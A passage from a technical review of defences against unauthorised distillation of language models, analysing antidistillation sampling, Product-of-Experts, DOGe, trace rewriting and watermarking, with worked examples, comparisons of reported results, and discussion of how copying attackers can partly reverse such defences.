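The full solution is slightly worse than the tilt against a passive student and slightly better against an adaptive one. The difference is small here, but it can be large when the attacker has a bigger budget. With a budget of 0.69, the provider could use a tilt with λ = 1.6, which leaves A with a probability of 7% and gives a passive student an average value of 0.36. With the same budget, it could instead delete A and rescale B and C to 0.6 and 0.4, which gives a passive student 0.60. A provider that tunes its defence against passive students would therefore choose the tilt. But an attacker who collects enough answers from the tilted model can train on A alone and get a value of 2. If the provider has deleted A,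 the attacker can do no better than B, which has a value of 1.

ADS and PoE both follow the simple rule with λ, so neither is designed to solve the full game.

### Why attackers can't simply reverse a defence

The formulas assume that the attacker knows the released probabilities exactly, but it only has a sample. If it sends each prompt once, it has no outputs to choose between. If it asks for ten answers in the three-output example, there is a 14% chance that A never appears, compared with 0.1% for the undefended teacher. When A does appear, the attacker has to give heavy weight to a few copies of it. By the usual formula for effective sample size, 1,000 defended answers with η = 1 are equivalent to about 560 unweighted ones.

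An attacker can make up for this with more queries. Asking the defended model three times and keeping the most valuable answer yields an average value of 1.30, the same as from a single query to the original model. The adaptation budget therefore depends partly on how many answers the attacker can get.

Long reasoning traces make exact reversal much harder, because small changes add up over many tokens. Suppose a teacher picks its preferred token with probability 0.9 at each of 1,000 positions, and a defence lowers this to 0.85. The divergence is only about 0.011 per token, but 10.9 over the whole trace. The number of samples needed to recover the original distribution by reweighting complete traces grows roughly as e raised to the total divergence, which here gives about 54,000 traces for each prompt. With far fewer traces, the attacker can still benefit from favouring the better ones, but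 it can't recover the undefended teacher's distribution as it did with three outputs.

Neither side knows the true values, either. If the provider's proxy student leads it to wrongly estimate the values of A, B and C as 1, 2 and 0, a tilt with λ = 1 lowers a passive student's average only to 0.96. An attacker who has the right values and tilts with η = 1 then gets 1.69. The attacker's estimates can also be wrong, because they depend on its held-out problems and on the student's weights at the time.

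The attack that Allouah and colleagues tested differs from the one in their theorem for practical reasons. At each training step, it takes a small batch of traces, computes v_grad for each using the student's current parameters, and weights each trace by e^{ηv} divided by the batch total. With their setting of η = 0.5, a trace whose v is 2 higher than another's gets 2.7 times the weight. The researchers recorded one trace per prompt, so weights that only compared answers to the same prompt would have had no effect. The attack instead favours traces for some prompts over others, which the formal game rules out by fixing the mix of prompts. The attack recovered much of the accuracy that the defences had removed, which is evidence that selecting data helps an attacker but doesn't directly test the formula for π_eff.

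Reweighting cannot recover an output that the provider never releases. If a provider shows only summaries, the full trace has zero probability of being released, and the attacker needs another source for the missing text, such as the trace-inversion models that Zhang and colleagues trained. Common sampling settings can have a similar effect on a smaller scale. Allouah and colleagues used teachers that drew each token from the most likely candidates that together held 95% of the probability, so a defence can remove a token completely by pushing it out of that group.

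### Other ways to state the problem

Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *DOGe*, measured success by the accuracy of real models instead of a value for each output. Their provider adjusts the weights θ of the teacher's final layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each token. It seeks to maximise

P_T(θ) − c · P_S(θ_S*(θ)),

where P_T is the teacher's performance, P_S is the student's, c sets the balance between them, and θ_S* are the weights the student reaches by minimising its imitation loss on the teacher's outputs. This is also a leader-follower game, but the follower is a passive student. It copies whatever it receives and never selects.

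This objective needs neither a KL budget nor an estimate of v, but the provider would have to train a new student every time it considered a change to θ. Li and colleagues instead train the teacher so that its token probabilities differ from those of several fixed proxy students. Their theorem that the defence harms students assumes that text which is hard for the proxies to learn is also hard for unseen students, which is most of what a provider would want the theorem to establish.

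Cheng and colleagues use a similar objective for image classifiers, but they separate the inputs that ordinary customers send from those the attacker sends, whereas Allouah and colleagues average over a single set of prompts for both. The separation is useful because an attacker who wants only mathematics would send a very different mix of prompts from the provider's customers. The answers that mathematicians receive could then change a lot even if the average ε is small.

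A broader attacker appears in the objective of Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*. They start from data poisoning, in which an adversary corrupts training data to damage the model that someone else will train on it. The provider is now the one doing the poisoning, and it chooses a data set D̃ to solve

max over D̃ in B of min over A in F of E_x[L(A(D̃); x)].

Here A is a complete training procedure, F is the set of procedures the attacker might use, and L is the loss of the resulting student. The attacker may filter, rewrite or reweight the data and may train any kind of model, so the reweighting student is only one member of F. The set B contains the releases the provider considers acceptable. It can be defined by a limit on the KL divergence, as in the game of Allouah and colleagues, or by a requirement that the text pass a detector. Hartman and colleagues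 add the detector because an attacker who can recognise altered traces can throw them away or ask again. They also show that the objectives behind ADS and DOGe are special cases in which the attacker trains on whatever it receives.

Because the formulation is so general, the problem has no formula for its solution. Hartman and colleagues test a defence that deletes influential sentences from finished traces, but they did not derive it by solving the objective. Under this formulation, if F includes the option of ignoring the provider's data and keeping the student as it was, a defence can at most reduce the attacker's benefit from distillation to zero.

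Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models*, leave the student out of the objective altogether. They consider an attacker who can see the teacher's logits, the raw scores from which it computes token probabilities. Let X be the prompt and the text so far, Y the correct next token, and Z the logits. They aim to minimise the conditional mutual information

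I(X; Z | Y) = I(X; Z) − I(Z; Y),

which measures how much the logits reveal about the context beyond identifying the correct token. If the logits pointed to the correct token and contained nothing else, this quantity would be zero, and copying them would be no better than training on correct answers.

To reduce it, Fang and colleagues multiply the logits by a trained matrix, and they prove that this can never increase the information. The proof doesn't show that the information falls. An invertible matrix leaves it unchanged, because anyone who knows the matrix can undo it, and theirs (the identity matrix plus a small correction) is normally invertible. Any practical effect therefore has to come from how the matrix is trained. Since they can't compute the mutual information between text and logits, they simulate a student and train the matrix so that the gradients from the altered logits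 point away from those from the original logits. After training, the two directions were about 101.5 degrees apart. This is close to the reasoning behind v_grad, although Fang and colleagues compare the gradient with the one from the undefended teacher, and v_grad compares it with progress on a task. Their defence also applies to logits, which many providers already restrict, and it gives no direct guarantee for an API that returns only text.

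### How well the assumptions hold

In the game of Allouah and colleagues, each output has a fixed value and the values are added up. But in real training data, a second copy of the same solution adds less training value than the first. A defence by Diao and colleagues exploits this. In its simplest version, which ignores prompts, the provider controls the random numbers behind each output so that the t-th request from every account receives the same result. Each customer still gets independent draws from the original model. An attacker who makes 1,000 requests from each of 50 accounts collects 50,000 outputs, but only 1,000 different ones.

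Diao and colleagues analyse how far a student's average loss on its training data can differ from its loss on new data. With K accounts and T requests from each, their bound on that gap normally shrinks in proportion to 1/√(KT). Under the defence it shrinks only as 1/√T, so with 50 accounts the bound is about seven times as large. In the game between provider and imitator, this defence would appear to do nothing, because it uses none of the fidelity budget and changes neither the value of each output nor the average value. The harm to the student comes from dependence between outputs, which a value for each output can't represent.

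The value of an example also changes as the student learns. The specialised mathematics model that Yang and colleagues trained gained little from examples beyond the first ten. The gradient value is accurate only for small steps from the current weights. The practical attack therefore recomputes the values throughout training, but a provider has to alter each answer before the student's training begins.

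A KL budget is also a poor measure of what customers lose. The model might almost never write a concise summary in place of its reasoning, yet many customers would accept one. Measurements by Hartman and colleagues show a related problem with perplexity, which measures how surprising a separate language model finds a text. On MATH, a strong setting of ADS lowered the teacher's accuracy from 54.7% to 40.2% and a language model judge's rating of the traces from 4.62 to 2.97 out of 5, but raised perplexity by only 2%. Deleting up to five sentences from each trace left the answers unchanged and the rating at 4.34, but raised perplexity by 24%. Perplexity is not the same as divergence from the teacher, but both depend on the text's probability, and here the more probable text was less useful.

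Allouah and colleagues deliberately restrict their attacker to reweighting, which makes it weaker than a real one. They point out that any more capable attacker could also reweight the same outputs, so the leakage they measure is a lower bound. Libon and colleagues specify an attacker by its query budget (how many calls it can make), its data budget (how many distinct prompts it has) and its interface profile (which inputs and outputs the API allows). In these terms, the reweighting attacker is limited because it sends each prompt once and receives only text. If it could make more calls than it had prompts, it could resend a prompt whenever the answer looked damaged.

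Some interfaces also let the attacker write the opening words of the model's response. This changes the distribution the outputs are drawn from, so the game does not cover it. According to Libon and colleagues, DeepSeek supports this feature, as did earlier Claude models, but Anthropic removed it starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

Libon and colleagues also assume that filtering and training place no burden on the attacker, because both happen on the attacker's own computers, where the provider can't limit them. On that view, ρ reflects how small a share of a finite set of answers the attacker can keep and still have enough to train on, rather than any expense to the attacker. A provider can tighten ρ only by limiting how many answers each attacker collects.

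## Defences that change how the model picks each word

In the game between provider and imitator, the provider's best response lowers the probability of each complete answer according to its value as training data. But a language model draws one token at a time, so applying this rule during generation means turning it into a change in next-token probabilities. Antidistillation sampling (ADS) and Product-of-Experts (PoE) both do this with a proxy student that runs alongside the teacher.

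### How antidistillation sampling scores a token

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) introduced ADS in *Antidistillation Sampling*. For each possible next token, they estimate whether training on it would make a student worse at a task the provider wants to protect. They measure this with a loss ℓ(θ_P), where θ_P are the proxy's weights. In their experiments, ℓ is the proxy's loss on reasoning traces that the teacher wrote for a held-out set of problems.

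A training step of size α on token z moves the proxy's weights in the direction ∇ln p(z; θ_P), where p is the token's probability given the text so far. The harm is the resulting rise in the loss:

Δ(z) = ℓ(θ_P + α∇ln p(z; θ_P)) − ℓ(θ_P).

Calculating this directly would require a separate gradient and loss evaluation for every token in the vocabulary, which can contain more than 50,000 tokens, and repeating the whole calculation at each position.

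Savani and colleagues avoid the problem in two steps. For small α, Δ(z)/α approaches the dot product ⟨∇ℓ(θ_P), ∇ln p(z; θ_P)⟩, which is the gradient value v_grad for a single token with its sign reversed. This dot product gives the rate at which the loss changes as the weights move to make z more likely. It also gives the rate at which ln p(z) changes as the weights move to raise the loss. The second reading is much cheaper to use, because the direction that raises the loss, g = ∇ℓ(θ_P), is the same for every token. The provider computes g once, stores two copies of the proxy with weights θ_P + εg and θ_P − εg, and estimates the harm as

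Δ̂(z) = [ln p(z; θ_P + εg) − ln p(z; θ_P − εg)] / 2ε.

The first copy is slightly worse at the task than the original proxy, and the second is slightly better. If the worse copy gives a token a higher probability than the better copy does, Δ̂ is positive, and training on that token should make the proxy worse. Each copy computes its next-token probabilities in the ordinary way, with one forward pass, and the difference gives a score for the whole vocabulary at once. The provider then samples from

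p_rel(z) ∝ exp(ln p_T(z)/τ + λΔ̂(z)),

where p_T is the teacher's probability, τ is the temperature and λ sets the strength of the defence. With λ = 0, this is ordinary sampling.

In the seat problem, where the right answer is 24, suppose the teacher gives the tokens 24, 72 and 96 probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. With ε = 0.01, the worse copy of the proxy gives them 0.198, 0.301 and 0.501, and the better copy gives them 0.202, 0.299 and 0.499. The scores are then −1.00, 0.33 and 0.20. With λ = 1 and τ = 1, the teacher's three probabilities are multiplied by 0.37, 1.40 and 1.22, and after normalising they become 0.39, 0.42 and 0.19. The most likely answer is now 72 instead of 24. A provider therefore has to keep λ low enough that most such changes affect the working and not the final answer.

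If the step ε is too small, rounding errors swamp the difference between the two copies, and if it is too large, the straight-line approximation fails. Savani and colleagues chose 0.01 after comparing the estimate with the exact derivative. Sampling with exact derivatives gave similar results but ran about eight times slower.

The strength λ has no fixed scale, because its effect depends on the size of g. In one example from Savani and colleagues, λ = 0.0065 cut the teacher's accuracy on school problems to 28%. Allouah and colleagues used the same teacher with λ = 0.052, and it still solved 82% of GSM8K. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats 0.0316 as a low setting and 0.18 as a high one. Comparisons between experiments should therefore use the teacher's loss of accuracy rather than λ.

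### What ADS achieved against a passive student

Savani and colleagues used DeepSeek's seven-billion-weight R1-distilled model as the teacher, with a proxy and a passive student from different companies, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B respectively. For comparison, they also raised the teacher's temperature, which makes its choices more random and lowers its accuracy without targeting a student.

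On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, the teacher scored 72%, and a student trained on its undefended outputs scored 52%. When a higher temperature lowered the teacher's accuracy by about 4%, the student stayed at about 52%. With the same drop in the teacher's accuracy, ADS lowered the student's score to 40%. On GSM8K, ADS lowered the teacher's score from 90% to 89% and the student's from 65% to 56%. A higher temperature that caused the same drop in the teacher's score did not affect the student's.

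At a stronger setting, the teacher still solved 70% of GSM8K, while the student scored lower than it had before distillation. With temperature alone, the student's score didn't fall that far until the teacher's had dropped to 20%. Savani and colleagues measured the student's score before distillation by putting worked examples in its prompt. This is a better baseline than a raw model's near-zero score because it approximates what the attacker already has.

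Two further tests support the gradient explanation. In the first, Savani and colleagues randomly shuffled the scores among the tokens and flipped their signs, which kept the size of the disturbance but removed its direction. They describe this as a strong baseline, and take the comparison with ADS as evidence that the gradients contain useful information. In the second, they tracked the student's loss during training, which fell as usual on the defended traces but rose on held-out traces. The student was therefore learning from the defended text, but what it learned made it worse at the task.

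A later experiment found much less benefit from ADS when it reduced the teacher's performance only slightly. In *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran ADS with the same three models as a comparison for their own defence. The table gives their averages over three runs on GSM8K.

| Sampling method | Teacher | Passive student |
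|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.90 | 89.4% | 57.5% |
| ADS, weakest setting | 89.2% | 60.5% |
| ADS, second setting | 84.5% | 56.3% |
| ADS, third setting | 79.1% | 50.8% |
| ADS, strongest setting | 66.3% | 40.4% |
| Temperature 1.50 | 59.8% | 56.1% |

The weakest setting gave no protection. The student scored clearly below its result under ordinary sampling only once the teacher had lost about ten points. At the strongest setting, the student fell below the 43.5% it scored without distillation. The temperature results agree with those of Savani and colleagues, since a teacher that had lost 30 points to random noise still produced a student that scored 56%.

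Allouah and colleagues used the same three models and found a far larger effect. ADS lowered their teacher's accuracy on GSM8K from 87.2% to 82.1% and the passive student's from 57% to 34%. In Dao and colleagues' experiments, the student's accuracy fell by about one point for nearly the same loss of teacher accuracy. Allouah and colleagues used a lower base temperature (0.6, compared with 0.9 or higher) and excluded the least likely tokens, but neither difference obviously explains a gap of more than 20 points. Dao and colleagues had less reason to tune ADS well than to tune their own method. Even so, a provider couldn't predict from these experiments how much protection it would get by giving up five points of accuracy.

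On MATH, a defence has much less to remove, because distillation raises the student's score by only a few points. Dao and colleagues' student scored 9.7% without distillation and between 13% and 14% after training on ADS traces, about the same as with ordinary sampling. Their settings also hardly changed the teacher's accuracy. Allouah and colleagues reduced the student's score from 15% to 9% while lowering the teacher's by less than one point, which may have removed all of the benefit of distillation.

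### Deriving Product-of-Experts

Allouah and colleagues wanted a value that was cheaper to compute than the one based on gradients. They used the gap between the log-probabilities that the teacher and the proxy assign to an answer:

v_gap(x, y) = ln π_ref(y | x) − ln π_stu(y | x),

where π_stu is now the proxy student. The gap is large when the teacher is much more likely than the proxy to write y, which suggests that y reflects something the proxy hasn't learned. Averaged over the undefended teacher's answers, v_gap equals D_KL(teacher‖proxy), the quantity that a student lowers when it trains on soft targets. It therefore measures how much the proxy still has to learn from the teacher, but it counts habits of style as well as mathematical skill.

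The defence follows by putting v_gap into the provider's rule, π_rel ∝ π_ref e^{−λv}. The exponential becomes (π_stu/π_ref)^λ, so

π_rel(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^{1−γ} π_stu(y | x)^γ,

with γ written in place of λ to avoid confusion with ADS. This is a geometric mixture of the two models. With γ = 0 the provider serves the teacher, and with γ = 1 it serves the proxy. A value above 1 would give the teacher's probabilities a negative exponent and favour text that the teacher would hardly ever write, so γ stays between 0 and 1.

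To generate an answer, the provider repeats four steps:

1. Compute the teacher's log-probability for every possible next token.
2. Compute the proxy's log-probabilities for the same text.
3. Multiply the first set by 1 − γ and the second by γ, add them, and divide by the temperature.
4. Turn the results back into probabilities, draw a token and append it to the text that both models will read next.

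Suppose that, in the seat problem, the proxy assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to 24, 72 and 96. With γ = 0.5 and a temperature of 1, the unnormalised weight of 24 is √(0.7 × 0.2) = 0.374. The weights of 72 and 96 are 0.245 and 0.224, so the total is 0.843. Dividing each weight by the total gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.29 and 0.27.

| | 24 | 72 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
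| Proxy | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Mixture, γ = 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Mixture, γ = 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Mixture, γ = 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.38 |

The gaps for the three tokens are 1.25, −0.41 and −1.61. Their average is 0.63 under the teacher's probabilities and 0.01 under the equal mixture's, so by this measure almost nothing is left for the proxy to learn. But the chance of the right answer falls from 70% to 44%. At γ = 0.75, the proxy's top choice, which is wrong, becomes the most likely answer.

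PoE needs no gradients because it gets both sets of log-probabilities from ordinary forward passes. ADS computes g in advance, so it doesn't compute gradients during generation either. PoE is still faster at generating text because it runs the proxy once per token, while ADS runs it twice. PoE also needs no held-out traces, so the provider doesn't have to choose a task to protect. Both methods combine scores token by token, so the proxy must share the teacher's vocabulary. An attacker's student can use a different vocabulary because it trains only on the text.

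Against a passive student, PoE did nearly as well as ADS. In Allouah and colleagues' tests on GSM8K with γ = 0.65, the teacher's accuracy fell from 87.2% to 81.6% and the student's from 57% to 39%. On MATH with γ = 0.75, the teacher's accuracy fell from 61.8% to 60.1% and the student's from 15% to 9%.

### What a token-by-token rule leaves out

The theorem behind both defences applies to complete answers. Under it, PoE should give each answer a probability proportional to the product of p_T^{1−γ} p_S^γ over all its tokens, where p_T and p_S are the teacher's and the proxy's probabilities. The practical algorithm instead normalises at every token, dividing each factor by the total over all possible next tokens. That total is 1 where the two models agree and smaller where they disagree, such as the 0.843 in the worked example. Dividing by it removes a penalty that the exact rule would place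 on lines of reasoning that lead to disagreement.

Suppose a solution can begin in two ways, and both models give each a probability of 0.5. After the first opening, the models agree on everything. After the second, they disagree at ten positions, each time by as much as in the worked example. The token-by-token rule chooses each opening half the time. The rule for whole answers multiplies the weight of the second opening by 0.843 ten times, which leaves 0.18, so it chooses the first opening 85% of the time. To apply that rule exactly, the provider would have to add up the weights of every possible continuation before choosing each token, which is impossible for a long trace.

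The approximation probably hurts customers more than attackers. The exact rule would tend to favour a method that the proxy could also follow, whereas the approximation lets the teacher start on a method that is hard for the proxy and then lowers the probability of the right token at each difficult step. PoE still sometimes changes the method. On the problem about a function with f(xy) = f(x)/y, the undefended teacher and ADS first derived the general form C/x, but PoE substituted x = 30 and y = 4/3 into the identity to get f(40) directly.

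ADS also picks each token without accounting for the tokens that might follow. Its scores for single tokens do add up to the right score for the whole trace, because the log-probability of a trace is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. But like any gradient value, the scores are accurate only for small training steps. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that either algorithm is the best defence for a given fidelity budget, and the case for both depends on experiments.

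### Whether harm to the proxy carries over to the attacker's model

For an attacker's student with weights θ_S, the harm from token z is ⟨∇ℓ(θ_S), ∇ln p(z; θ_S)⟩. The derivation does not connect this to the corresponding quantity for the proxy, and the two models may differ in size, design and vocabulary. The defence therefore relies on the assumption that tokens which harm the proxy will also harm the student. This is plausible because different language models learn from similar text.

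Savani and colleagues supported the assumption with their Llama student and Qwen proxy. Their results were broadly similar when the teacher, proxy and student all came from the Qwen family or all from the Llama family. Dao and colleagues made a more direct comparison by keeping Qwen2.5-3B as the ADS proxy and training three students, including Qwen2.5-3B itself, on GSM8K traces.

| ADS teacher | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-3B |
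|---|---|---|---|
| 89.7% | 61.0% | 39.1% | 77.7% |
| 84.0% | 55.7% | 38.1% | 75.1% |
| 78.9% | 50.4% | 35.1% | 68.2% |
| 64.8% | 38.6% | 29.7% | 54.3% |

Llama lost 22 points between the weakest setting and the strongest, Google's Gemma lost nine and Qwen lost 23. If ADS worked mainly by exploiting peculiarities of the proxy, Qwen should have lost much more than Llama. The harm seems to carry over to other models, perhaps because some of it comes from text that would be bad training data for any model. But these are single runs, and Dao and colleagues give no undefended or undistilled scores for Gemma or Qwen in this test, so we can't tell from the table whether those students gained anything from the traces. All three students are also close to the proxy in size, whereas a company copying a commercial model would probably train a much larger one.

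Over the same range of settings, the teacher lost 25 points, more than any of the students. Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, argue that a defence that takes as many points from the teacher as from the student is no better than deploying a worse model. By that standard, strengthening ADS was a bad trade against all three students. The standard may be too strict, though, because a worse teacher doesn't necessarily produce a worse student. In Dao and colleagues' temperature results, for example, random noise took 30 points from the teacher and almost none from the student.

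Ullah and Khojasteh adapted ADS to image classifiers, where it clearly failed their test. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, one setting lowered the teacher's accuracy by 12.2 points and the student's by only 5.9. They traced the failure to Δ̂, which does not account for the teacher's confidence. A disturbance that has no effect on a confident prediction reverses a close one, so the teacher makes an error while the probabilities that the student learns from barely change. They solved this by limiting λ for each image so that the top class never changes. The teacher then loses no accuracy, and the student loses 17.4 points.

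That solution would not work the same way for a text API. If the most likely token never changes, a model that always picks it writes the same text as before, and an attacker can train on that text. Changing text without changing its usefulness is harder than changing probabilities while keeping the label the same. Some text can be changed this way, because many close choices between tokens concern only wording, but Δ̂ doesn't distinguish those from choices between a right number and a wrong one.

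PoE depends on the proxy in a different way, because it can protect only abilities that the proxy lacks. If the proxy gave all three tokens the same probabilities as the teacher, including 0.7 for 24, PoE would leave them unchanged. An attacker whose student gave 24 only 0.1 could then learn the step in full. If the attacker's student is stronger than the proxy, PoE lowers the quality of steps that the student can already do, which makes answers worse for customers while barely hindering the attacker. A provider could protect more by choosing a weaker proxy, but the mixture would then pull every answer towards a worse model.

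### How far Product-of-Experts differs from a weaker model

Allouah and colleagues' main results use γ = 0.65 for GSM8K and γ = 0.75 for MATH, so the proxy has most of the weight. The geometric mixture is the distribution π that minimises

(1 − γ) D_KL(π‖teacher) + γ D_KL(π‖proxy).

At γ = 0.65, a departure from the proxy therefore counts nearly twice as much as the same departure from the teacher. In the seat example, the mixture then has a divergence of 0.29 from the teacher and only 0.08 from the proxy. Using this mixture looks a lot like serving the smaller model with some help from the larger one.

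Because the mixture averages log-probabilities rather than probabilities, a very confident model can outweigh an unsure one. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the teacher gives the right one a probability of 0.999 while the proxy gives it 0.4. With γ = 0.65, an ordinary weighted average would be 0.61. The geometric mixture gives 0.90, or 0.97 at the temperature of 0.6 that Allouah and colleagues used. The teacher therefore largely determines the token when it is nearly certain, and the proxy has more influence when the teacher has several reasonable options. This could explain why the defended teacher lost less than two points on MATH with three quarters of the weight on the proxy.

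In reasoning traces, many of the open choices concern style. On the seat problem, the undefended teacher wrote a long, conversational trace that solved it in two ways and checked each calculation, while the PoE version listed only four steps. Allouah and colleagues found that PoE traces were often much shorter and usually kept the logical structure but dropped hesitation and repetition. Lippmann and Yang's experiments suggest that this reflective style accounts for much of what a small student gains from a trace. PoE may therefore protect the teacher partly by removing a style that attackers can also get from open models.

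Allouah and colleagues varied γ from 0.50 to 0.75 on GSM8K and from 0.70 to 0.90 on MATH, but left out the obvious comparison, γ = 1, which is the proxy alone. Dao and colleagues' transfer test gives a rough idea of what it might show. Qwen2.5-3B, the model Allouah and colleagues used as their proxy, scored about 78% on GSM8K after training on lightly defended traces from the same teacher. The teacher defended with PoE scored 81.6%. On GSM8K, then, PoE's customers may be getting a model only a few points better than a fine-tuned copy of the proxy, which anyone can download and train. MATH is harder and would probably separate the two models more, but there is no comparable score for Qwen2.5-3B on it.

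A second missing comparison is with a student trained on the proxy's own solutions. Yang and colleagues' ten-example tests showed that a weaker teacher can be better to copy. If a Llama student trained on Qwen2.5-3B's solutions also scored about 39% on GSM8K, PoE would protect no better than serving the smaller model. If the student scored close to the 57% it reaches with the undefended teacher, the mixture would be harder to learn from than either model alone.

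## Defences that retrain the teacher, rewrite its text or vary its style

ADS and PoE run a proxy student alongside the teacher and use it for every token. A provider can avoid that extra computation by training the defence into the teacher beforehand, or by editing each answer after the teacher finishes it. Other recent designs coordinate the random choices used to generate answers, or change the teacher's style only for customers the provider suspects of copying it.

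### Training the final layer

Li and colleagues built DOGe by retraining only the teacher's final layer. They had the teacher answer problems from GSM8K, or from a general set of instructions called Tulu, and then trained the layer on those answers for 100 steps. The training lowers

L = L_SFT − c · (1/N) Σᵢ D_KL(p_T ‖ pᵢ),

where L_SFT is the ordinary loss on the answers, p_T stands for the teacher's next-token probabilities and pᵢ for those of the i-th of N proxy students. The first term keeps the teacher accurate, and the second moves its predictions away from the proxies'. (Li and colleagues print a plus sign, which would have the opposite effect, but they describe the training as raising the divergence.) The second term applies only to the reasoning trace, so it puts no direct pressure on the final answer.

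PoE lowers this divergence between the teacher and the proxy, because a student gains little from text it could have written itself. DOGe raises it, which is meant to make the text too unfamiliar for a student to learn from. But a stronger teacher would also differ more from the proxy, so a high divergence could mean that the text is more advanced rather than harder to learn from.

The defence is part of the weights, so it adds no computation when the model generates each token. The provider can also keep an undefended copy of the layer and swap the two. Li and colleagues tested DOGe on the R1-distilled teacher with seven billion weights, using Qwen2.5-3B as the proxy and GSM8K for the defensive training. The table gives the changes they report, in percentage points. ARC contains school science questions, and CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge.

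| Test | Teacher | Llama-3.2-1B student | Gemma 3 1B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +1.5 | −12.9 | −22.7 |
| MATH | +0.8 | −20.8 | −20.4 |
| ARC | −2.4 | −18.9 | −31.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | −0.1 | −9.0 | −39.0 |

The students' losses are hard to interpret. Li and colleagues describe the comparison student in one place as distilled from the undefended teacher and in another as the original model without distillation. The loss of 20.8 points on MATH is also puzzling. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.2-1B scored only 8.2% on MATH after training on undefended traces from the same teacher, and a student starting from that score could not lose 20.8 points.

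DOGe also works only within a narrow range of strengths. Li and colleagues used c = 0.00003. At a third of that value, the students lost little accuracy, and at about three times that value, the accuracy of both teacher and student fell almost to zero. Even at the standard setting, a language model judge classified 19% to 31% of the traces as unnatural, depending on the test. In *Antidistillation is Cheap*, Ngo and Chattopadhyay applied DOGe to Google's Gemma 3 12B at the higher strength. The average response grew from 247 tokens to 1,465, and some responses switched to another language or repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. The early part of a response was often still sound, and a student trained on the unfiltered responses learned from these early parts and reached 91% accuracy.

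### Having a second model rewrite the trace

Ma and colleagues leave the teacher unchanged and have a second model rewrite its trace before the customer sees it. In their main experiments, the teacher was again the R1-distilled model and the rewriter was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model with about 120 billion weights. The simplest instruction told the rewriter to make the trace "unhelpful for knowledge distillation while maintaining the correct final answer".

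They also searched for a better instruction, in five rounds of three steps:

1. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, reads the instructions tried so far with their scores and proposes three new ones. A random search around the best instruction adds three more.
2. The rewriter applies each new instruction to traces for 100 GSM8K problems.
3. Three small proxy students train on the rewritten traces. The instruction's score is the average amount by which their accuracy on 100 other problems falls.

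The search therefore measures the accuracy of real students after distillation. Li and colleagues included this accuracy in their formal objective but couldn't train against it directly. The winning instruction is to use an "esoteric, formal, and densely technical lexicon" that makes the reasoning less clear to non-specialists. This is an effective defence against students, but it also makes the reasoning harder for many customers to follow.

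| Training data | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, undefended traces | 30.1% | 57.7% | 74.9% |
| GSM8K, rewritten traces | 5.9% | 8.6% | 13.6% |
| GSM8K, answers only | 4.2% | 5.2% | 6.1% |
| MATH, undefended traces | 8.2% | 15.4% | 44.2% |
| MATH, rewritten traces | 5.3% | 8.2% | 13.7% |
| MATH, answers only | 6.5% | 6.8% | 10.4% |

Students trained on the rewritten traces did little better than students trained on final answers alone. Griot and colleagues found that training on answers alone can damage a model, so these scores may reflect damage from training as well as information missing from the traces. An attacker whose student did this badly would discard it and keep the original model.

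Ma and colleagues also report that rewriting raised the teacher's accuracy from 88.8% to 91.6% on GSM8K and by about 22 points on MATH. They attribute this to the rewriter correcting the teacher's mistakes. That is easy for a model with 120 billion weights when the teacher has only seven billion. But a provider that owned the larger model would normally use it to answer customers directly. Ma and colleagues' GSM8K tests with other pairs of models, again with Llama-3.2-3B as the student, are therefore more informative.

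| Teacher and rewriter (billions of weights) | Teacher, original | Teacher, rewritten | Student, original traces | Student, rewritten traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 120 | 88.8% | 91.6% | 57.7% | 8.6% |
| 7 and 20 | 88.8% | 89.3% | 57.7% | 23.6% |
| 7 and 7 | 88.8% | 88.1% | 57.7% | 30.2% |
| 120 and 120 | 93.5% | 93.3% | 54.5% | 19.9% |

When the rewriter was no stronger than the teacher, the teacher's accuracy fell by less than a point and the student's fell by 27.5 or 34.6 points. On accuracy alone, this is a better trade-off than Allouah and colleagues obtained on GSM8K with ADS or PoE, each of which lowered the teacher's accuracy by more than five points.

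The wording of the instruction doesn't fully explain the effect. When Ma and colleagues asked the teacher itself to solve problems in the same technical style, the student trained on those traces scored within 3% of its result on ordinary traces. They conclude that the provider needs to obtain good reasoning before degrading it. A simpler explanation is that the small teacher didn't follow the style instruction very well.

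They also tried using gradients instead of a written instruction to alter the text. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers. Their method shifts those numbers in small steps to raise a proxy student's loss, then replaces each altered list with the nearest real token. It changed more than 100 tokens in an average GSM8K trace but harmed students less than the written instructions did. Replacing the altered lists with real tokens may undo part of the shift, and the gradients come from a proxy rather than the actual student.

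The same rewriter can plant a watermark, a hidden association that helps the provider identify a copy later but doesn't prevent copying. Ma and colleagues inserted the statement "x137 = 666" into 10% of the traces and then asked suspected students to complete "x137 =". With five queries, they identified the Llama student with eight billion weights in every trial, but the one with three billion in only 55% of trials. With 20 queries, they identified the smaller student in 99% of trials. The false alarm rate never exceeded 2%.

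### Changing how the trace is organised

Technical language makes a trace harder for people to follow and for student models to learn from. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, looked for changes that would affect only the student model. Their method, PART, removes remarks such as "Hmm" and "Wait", and puts the result of each step before the working.

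The first change relies on the way training treats unexpected tokens. If a student assigns probability p_k to each possible token k and the correct token is y, the squared size of the gradient with respect to the student's raw scores is

Σₖ p_k² + 1 − 2p_y.

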